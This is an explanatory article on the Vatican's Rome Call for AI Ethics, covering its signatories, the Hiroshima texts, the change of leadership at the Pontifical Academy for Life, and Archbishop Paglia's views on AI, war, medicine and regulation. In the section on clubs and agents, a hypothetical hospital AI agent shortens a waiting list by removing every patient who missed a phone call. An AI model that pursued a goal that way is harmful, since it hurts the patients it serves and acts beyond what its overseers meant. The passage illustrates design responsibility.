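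It was hard to bring Jewish and Muslim representatives together nine months into the war in Gaza. Ciucci told Religion News Service that the religions could sit at one table to do something for humanity, but that if they sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive". The report appears in Christian Today as *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024).

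The meeting produced two new texts. Benanti presented the first, a page on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound and had barely entered public debate when the Call appeared. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* revisits the six principles. Transparency now means that users must be able to recognize machine-made content immediately. Accountability now requires standards that certify where digital content comes from and a reliable way to trace the history of an image or recording. Inclusion extends to the world's languages and cultures. The Addendum is more specific than the Call on these points, and someone could test a product against its transparency and accountability requirements. Its paragraphs on reliability and privacy add almost nothing.

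The organizers issued the other text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), which called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the abolition of nuclear weapons and a commitment not to use AI to harm or destroy life.

Francis sent a message that Paglia read aloud. In *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, Francis (2024) repeated what he had told G7 leaders a month earlier, that a machine can choose among options using criteria or statistics, but deciding takes practical wisdom and only people can do it. He therefore argued that governments should reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and ultimately ban their use. He wanted no machine ever to choose to kill a person. McLellan (2024), in *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*, described this as a request for the participants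 to campaign together for a ban.

Neither the Call nor the Addendum mentions weapons. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco sent senior executives to Hiroshima, but their signatures committed them to nothing on weapons, the subject Francis cared most about that day. A company could sign the Call and sell targeting software to an army without breaking any explicit rule in it, although it would have trouble reconciling the sale with the passages on protecting human beings.

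### From Paglia to Pegoraro

Paglia turned 80 in April 2025, the month Francis died. On 27 May the new pope, Leo XIV, named the Academy's chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro, to succeed Paglia. Otamendi (2026), in *Papal boost to the Pontifical Academy for Life*, dates Pegoraro's presidency from the following day. Pegoraro also took over the Foundation, and the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) calls him the new president of both. Ciucci and Benanti, who handle the Call day to day, kept their posts.

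*Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (De Persis, 2025) announced on 13 June that the American chip designer had joined. Salesforce, which sells business software, signed on 27 October, and Pegoraro said the point was to put ethics into practice, not merely to state abstract principles. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Civil society* page lists five smaller bodies added between October 2025 and January 2026, including a girls' school in Dallas and a Shia Muslim association.

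Much of the Foundation's recent activity consists of agreements with other institutions. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) describes a three-year memorandum with the UN-established University for Peace, in force since 1 February 2026. The memorandum provides for joint teaching, research exchanges and publications, with a separate agreement for each program. Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March and announced a master's degree on peace, AI and dialogue between religions. The Foundation also reports that the Academy signed a memorandum on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November. It calls this a new partnership, though the Forum had already helped organize the signings of 2023 and 2024.

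The Call's position inside the Vatican is less secure than this activity suggests. Leo approved new statutes for the Academy on 27 February 2026. The *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) does not mention AI, the Rome Call or the RenAIssance Foundation. It describes an institute for the study of human life with close ties to medicine. It also creates a class of "supporters" who contribute to the Academy's activities and whom the Secretariat of State must clear first. A future president may continue with the Call but is not required to.

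Leo has also created a Vatican commission on AI. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates it for the first year, and the Academy for Life is one of its seven member bodies, according to the dicastery's *Pope Leo XIV*. The Academy is therefore now one of several Vatican bodies that speak on AI. Pegoraro still presents the Call as current. At a conference the Academy held with the consulting firm Deloitte on 25 May 2026, the day Leo published his encyclical on AI, Pegoraro said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026).

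### What a signatory promises

The terms of membership are on the website, in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us*. An organization that endorses the Call must do four things:

- make concrete commitments to apply the principles
- promote the principles in its field and bring in other possible signatories
- report the initiatives it takes
- give the Call visibility

In return it gets formal membership, a place in a network and publicity on the Call's website.

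Two of the four duties are about spreading the Call. The other two could have some force, but the page doesn't say what counts as a concrete commitment, who receives the reports, how often they are due or whether anyone publishes them. It provides for no audit, deadline or procedure for expelling a member. The Foundation's 2023 release says the Call "binds its signatories to comply" with its principles, but in practice they risk only public embarrassment if they are caught breaking them.

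The Mission Report would be a natural place to publish what signatories had done. It lists conferences, signatures, promotional videos that Smith shared on social media, Benanti's appointment to a UN advisory body on AI and the work of the study center. It doesn't describe any product that a signatory changed, delayed or withdrew because of the Call.

The page lists stricter conditions for joining. Organizations should already have shown through concrete actions that they want to invest in AI ethics, and they should have done nothing incompatible with the principles. The page doesn't specify who checks this. Read strictly, the second condition would exclude most large technology companies, so the Foundation presumably applies it somewhat leniently.

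These entry conditions also make the Call's effect hard to measure. If the Foundation picks companies that already have ethics programs, the fact that they have such programs later doesn't show that the Call made a difference. Gil's list from 2021 and Paglia's remark about Cisco's existing commitment both have this problem. Dave West, a regional president at Cisco, described good governance as "a journey — not a destination" in Cisco's *In Hiroshima, a call for peaceful, ethical AI*, and said the company would update its approach as uses, standards and regulations changed. That is sensible, but nobody could show that Cisco had broken such a commitment. Better evidence would be a decision that cost a signatory money and that could be traced to the Call in the signatory's own records.

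### The missing developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have probably not signed. When Salesforce joined, the Academy named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of global technology leaders that had already signed. It would probably have included Google or OpenAI if either had signed. The headlines on the Foundation's news page from mid-2024 to November 2026 don't mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta either.

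The corporate signatories mostly supply the chips, networks, cloud computing and business software that surround AI models. They still make important decisions, such as which customers to serve and what their products may do. But under the Call, ethics should be part of AI design from the first stage, and companies that haven't signed do most of that early work for the most widely used general-purpose models.

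### Cheap credit or a standing forum

A critic can argue from these facts that a careless company could get the same credit for signing as a careful one. The Vatican offers a ceremony, an archbishop's praise and a link to a respected moral authority in return for a signature and some publicity for the Call. The exchange has commercial value. Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, told Religion News Service that clients increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy, and a Vatican document is a good thing to show them. When Salesforce signed, its president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, mentioned Agentforce, the company's AI agent product, as an example of trusted innovation.

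Ciucci argues that the Call is a method of dialogue as well as a statement of principles. Presenting the agreement with the University for Peace, he said that powerful technologies require places where institutions, universities, religious communities and companies "can truly engage with one another". The record partly supports him. Microsoft and IBM returned for the anniversary in 2021, the signing in 2023 and Hiroshima in 2024, showing more sustained involvement than many charters get from their sponsors. At Hiroshima, the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the Call embodied the spirit that global AI governance needed.

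The Call's wording has also spread. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) adopts the six principles almost unchanged and credits the Academy, though it improves the definition of reliability to "consistent, accurate, and trustworthy results". This is modest evidence, because the organization's Japanese branch had co-hosted the Hiroshima event. Adoption by a regulator, or by a company with no ties to the Vatican, would be stronger evidence. The wording also sometimes changes, as in Sapienza's 2020 announcement, which listed "integrity" where the Call has "reliability".

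The forum's published speeches consist almost entirely of agreement. Francis was the main exception. He objected to the use of algorithms to decide asylum cases and the use of machines to choose whom to kill. Signatories already promise to report what they do. Without changing the Call, the Foundation could publish those reports side by side, so that outsiders could begin to tell careful companies from careless ones.

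## Paglia's views on AI, human dignity, medicine and law

Paglia has explained his views on AI in speeches, interviews and a book, *L'algoritmo della vita* ("The Algorithm of Life", 2024). His views are more openly religious than the Rome Call. He also wants binding international law, which the Call cannot provide.

In February 2025, Paglia said, "The real risk is that we technologize the human instead of humanizing technology," the Catholic Business Journal reported. A hospital would technologize the human, for example, if it reduced patients to what a machine can measure instead of fitting the machine to their needs.

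### The club and the agent

In June 2024 Paglia told Rociola that AI is a human product like a club, which people could use to hunt or to kill one another. He accepted that AI is riskier than a club and that the risk grows as the technology advances, but said "the logic is always the same". He argued that because people make the instrument, they must set its purposes and regulate it.

Comparing AI to a club keeps responsibility with people, so a company cannot blame its algorithm. But the comparison doesn't fit Paglia's own description of the technology. *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms* (Piccione, 2023) reports a speech to journalists in which Paglia said that what makes AI unique is "its ability to act on its own". Unlike a club, AI adapts its behavior to the situation and analyzes the effects of what it has already done.

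An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Unlike someone who swings a club and chooses where it lands, a person who gives an agent a goal leaves the choice of means to the agent. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent removes every patient who has missed a phone call. It would be odd to call this misuse, because the goal was good and nobody meant any harm. The mistakes were in how the designers specified the goal, what the hospital allowed the agent to do, and whether anyone checked its work.

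Paglia has only partly addressed how AI differs from older tools. He recognized the autonomy of AI in 2023, and in 2024 he listed autonomous machines among the dangers to civilians in war, but he treated the difference as one of degree. His practical program is better than his comparison of AI with older tools. Algorethics applies before anyone uses a system, which makes sense only if bad design can do harm even when users mean well. Paglia's journal article *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* also takes up a question that comes before any question about use: "What do we want to be able to do?" The theologian Dietmar Mieth had used it as a book title in the 1990s.

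Francis was more careful with a similar comparison when he spoke to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, the day after Paglia's interview appeared. According to the text in Il Corriere del Giorno's *Discorso Papa G7* (2024), he recalled that people had used flint knives both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other. He then called AI a still more complex tool, almost "sui generis" (in a class of its own), because it can adapt to its task and make choices independently of its user, whereas a simple tool stays under its user's control.

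### Machines without bodies

For Paglia, "the decisive issue" is that AI systems have no body. In the 2023 speech he said that they process abstract streams of data and only imitate the appearance of conversation. Piccione quotes him as saying that they do not speak or listen to us "because they do not even know we exist". He was talking about AI in general, but his description fits chatbots best, and he gave the speech less than four months after the release of ChatGPT.

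This belief is rooted in the Christian doctrine that the Word of God became flesh. Paglia added that "it did not become an avatar", with Ishiguro's forecast of a synthetic humanity in mind. If God took a human body, bodies have a worth that no advance in computing can reduce. Paglia can also use this argument to answer people who worry that machines now outperform humans at intellectual work, because on this view human dignity never depended on being the most intelligent.

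Someone who does not share Paglia's belief needs another reason to think the body is decisive. One reason may be that understanding requires a life in which things can hurt or matter. Many philosophers disagree and think the right organization of information would be enough in any material. Paglia stated his position in the speech without arguing against theirs. His position also requires "body" to mean a living body, since a robot has a body of a kind.

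The risks Paglia describes do not depend on whether an AI understands what it produces, since a chatbot can mislead a lonely person either way. On an Italian television program, the host Alessio Viola read Paglia a question that an AI had written about his book. Paglia replied that the question was fair but perhaps incomplete, because the AI had probably not read the whole book. Il Sussidiario, which reported the exchange, also reported his view that love and feelings can only be human.

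Paglia told Rociola that OpenAI had expected to need ten years to create ChatGPT and had taken three. He argued that ethics and law adapt more slowly than that, and that "we have to learn to run faster".

### Algocracy and the owners of data

In an article from the weeks before 19 February 2020, OFCS quoted Paglia as saying that if there is algocracy there must also be algorethics, and that technology which does not serve humanity "doubles discrimination". The quotation predates both the signing of the Call and the pope's use of "algorethics", but it doesn't show who coined the word.

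By 2023 Paglia was describing algorethics as a guide for AI rather than "an instrument of containment". He based it on four principles of Catholic social teaching: the dignity of the person, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the smallest community able to make them well.

A guide can help a company that wants to behave well, but it does little about one that profits from behaving badly. Paglia knows such companies exist. In the same speech he recommended Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting data about people to predict and influence what they do. He told Rociola that the data people unknowingly give the technology giants had become an unimaginable source of wealth, and that unregulated AI could endanger democracies. Zuboff's main examples are Google and Facebook, but she also includes Microsoft, the Call's first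 corporate partner.

### Healing, enhancement and old age

Paglia sees great potential for AI in medicine and mentioned surgery to Allaire as one of its uses, but he made these remarks in passing. He did not say in either interview how far a doctor should rely on a diagnostic program, or who should decide when the program's diagnosis differs from the doctor's.

Paglia is more worried about technology that redesigns people. He told Allaire that new technologies could radically transform the human being because the genome can now be modified. Francis had raised a related objection when he met the Academy in February 2023. He said it was paradoxical to speak of an "augmented" man while forgetting that the body concerns the good of the whole person and is more than a biological organism.

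The line between healing and enhancement is hard to draw. An artificial limb controlled by brain waves, which the Academy discussed in 2019, restores a lost function, but similar technology might let a healthy worker operate machinery faster than her colleagues. The distinction therefore depends on the patient's condition and the purpose of the device. Old age makes it harder to draw, because some memory loss at eighty is normal, and a device that prevented it could count as either healing or enhancement.

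The fullest Catholic treatment of the question is now Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, which is a papal letter of high teaching authority. Leo accepts technology that relieves suffering, but he objects to the idea that human beings are something to be perfected or surpassed, because it makes it easier to regard some lives as less useful. He also argues that it is unjust for some regions to spend heavily on dreams of enhancement for a few people while others lack the equipment to save millions of lives. This second argument is easier to apply, since a health ministry can compare the cost of enhancement with the cost of lifesaving equipment.

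Outside the Academy, Paglia chaired an Italian health ministry commission on care for the elderly from 2020. Its work led to a 2023 law that favors care at home. The Call's request for offline services for older people reflects a similar concern. Leo XIV is more specific about machines as companions, writing that technology can help people organize care but that simulated affection is especially risky where real relationships are missing. By that standard, an app that helps a nurse plan her visits would be easier to justify than a chatbot that replaces those visits.

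### Work and war

Paglia does not discuss work in his 2023 speech or in his interviews with Rociola and Allaire. Leo XIV discusses it at length in the encyclical, and wants companies that introduce automation to take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say. None of the Call's six principles is that specific about employment.

War is a more constant theme for Paglia. In an article published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2024), he followed Francis in listing new technologies alongside the nuclear bomb and environmental devastation as ways humanity could destroy itself. Five months later he warned Rociola about drones, cyberattacks and autonomous machines. He told Allaire in 2025 that a technological imbalance could cause conflicts "perhaps worse than nuclear ones". The Call does not address weapons, which is a gap by its own sponsor's standards.

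In the encyclical, Leo XIV rules out entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He also wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, so that nobody can shift the blame to "the machine".

### From a promise to a treaty

Paglia thinks that voluntary commitment has some force. He told Allaire that the Call belongs to those who sign it, because they take on a responsibility. But he has also been asking for binding law since at least January 2024. Francis had called for a "binding treaty" on the development and use of AI in his message for that year's World Day of Peace, and Paglia wrote in the IHU article that the pope was right and the matter was urgent.

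In June 2024 Paglia proposed that all the world's governments agree on ethical and legal rules for AI, as they had for nuclear energy and the climate. He considered a G7 without China a problem, since China also has advanced AI. By February 2025 he was saying, "I dream of an agreement similar to the Paris Climate Accord of 2015," according to the Catholic Business Journal. He was particularly concerned with big data, and he called on the G20 and the United Nations to take responsibility.

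His two models would work differently. Most countries have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check how they use nuclear material. Under the Paris agreement, each country chooses its own climate target and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. An AI agreement like the Paris one would improve on the Call by adding fixed dates and public reports, but it would not restrain a government that set itself an easy target. The nuclear model is closer to what a ban on autonomous weapons would need. For data, Paglia has named the forums for negotiation but has not said what countries should promise.

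### The European law

The European Union already has a binding law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk:

- It bans a small number of uses, such as social scoring.
- It allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rate borrowers, if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.
- It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.
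- It imposes few or no new duties on most other software.

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the first duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the high-risk requirements take effect later.

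The Act gives legal force to two of the Call's more specific ideas. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand a clear account of the part AI played. Both ideas were in circulation before 2020, so the Call can't be credited with them.

Paglia has come closest to commenting on the Act in a remark to Allaire in February 2025, about a week after its bans took effect. He said that Europe already had shared rules, but that they had been written without the direct involvement of politics and the big technology companies, and that such rules have "little meaning and little value". He did not name the Act, but he very likely meant it.

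This is mostly wrong as a criticism of the Act. Elected politicians negotiated it, technology companies lobbied hard over it, and it applies to foreign firms that sell AI in the EU. His point is stronger if he meant that European rules cannot govern AI without American and Chinese cooperation. A better argument for a treaty is that the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the danger that worries him most.

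His wish to have companies help write the rules is also in tension with the encyclical. Leo XIV asks for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight because those who control data and computing power might otherwise shape the rules. Paglia, an experienced mediator, wants everyone to take part. Regulators need technical knowledge from companies but must also be able to overrule them.

### The Call's place in papal teaching

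Paglia's views are close to what the Vatican has taught about AI since 2024. In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that warned against lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Jesuit Spadaro (2026), the note also distinguished human from artificial intelligence because intelligence in the full sense includes conscience and openness to truth. Spadaro's commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas*, shares its title with Leo's encyclical. The encyclical has greater authority than the note and also contains Paglia's argument about the body, since Leo writes that artificial intelligences have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not understand what they produce.

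The Call itself is much less visible. Leo XIV names neither the Rome Call nor algorethics in the encyclical's three chapters on AI, society and war, and a footnote listing six earlier Church texts on AI omits the Call. Its lower status only partly explains the omission, because the list includes a study by the International Theological Commission, which is also an advisory body. The list does include the G7 speech in which, as Paglia pointed out to Allaire, Francis spoke of the Call as a means of promoting new rules.

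The idea behind algorethics has caught on more than the word. Leo writes that social justice must shape the design of AI from the outset, which is close to ethics by design. But in discussing "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, he argues that making AI more moral does not solve the problem while a small group decides what counts as moral. He says people must be able to debate the ethical framework openly. This objection also applies to algorethics, because a small group drafted the Call without holding a public debate first, although people from many traditions have since accepted it.

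Leo has also questioned whether ethics alone is enough. USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* quotes him as saying that ethical action needs an account of what a human being is. Paglia's argument about embodiment provides such an account, but the Call, written for people of every belief and none, mostly doesn't provide one.

*Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), the order that established the Vatican's AI commission, gives the Academy one representative, like every other member. The members are to share information about their AI projects and about policies for using AI inside the Holy See. They first met on 17 June 2026, according to *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026). The order gives the commission no role in supervising companies, so it will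 not provide the checks on companies that the Call lacks.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his 30 October 2026 address to a meeting organized by the Academy, Leo XIV (2026) came close to judging declarations like the Call. He said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that there is a lack of institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people who are harmed. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

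### Paglia's interviews in 2026

Paglia has continued to discuss AI in retirement. On 19 July he spoke about the encyclical on Radio Radicale's program *Puntini sull'AI* (2026). The conversation covered the power of the large platforms, work, the line between care and enhancement, and common rules for civil and military AI. It also covered algorethics and algocracy, so Paglia's terms remain in use alongside Leo's.

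On 11 August he again argued that "AI remains a tool" and that "the real problem is the use that man makes of it" (Sky TG24, *Monsignor Paglia*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, Leo had argued in an encyclical that it is not enough to ask whether people use a system for good or bad purposes, because its design and data already contain choices about whom and what to value. Spadaro considers the claim that such systems are not neutral to be the encyclical's first doctrinal novelty, although Francis had made the same point in his speech for the Call's signing.

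The two positions are closer than they sound. Leo told the October meeting that machines are "tools, not persons", and he opposed giving them legal personality because it could hide the people responsible for harm. Paglia's comparison with a club also places responsibility on people, but his remark in August leaves out that a tool can be badly designed.

In October, Paglia repeated that technology must serve people, according to Zazoom's *Ai monsignor Paglia* (2026), which summarises an Adnkronos news agency report. In a video interview published on 26 November, *L'IA sia al servizio dell'umano, non viceversa* (Macaluso, 2026), he discussed AI's part in how people acquire knowledge and the value of critical thinking. Critical thinking helps a student who can check a chatbot's answer against a book, but it is less useful to a job applicant whom an algorithm has rejected without giving a reason.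 The applicant would need the duty of explanation and a law to enforce it.
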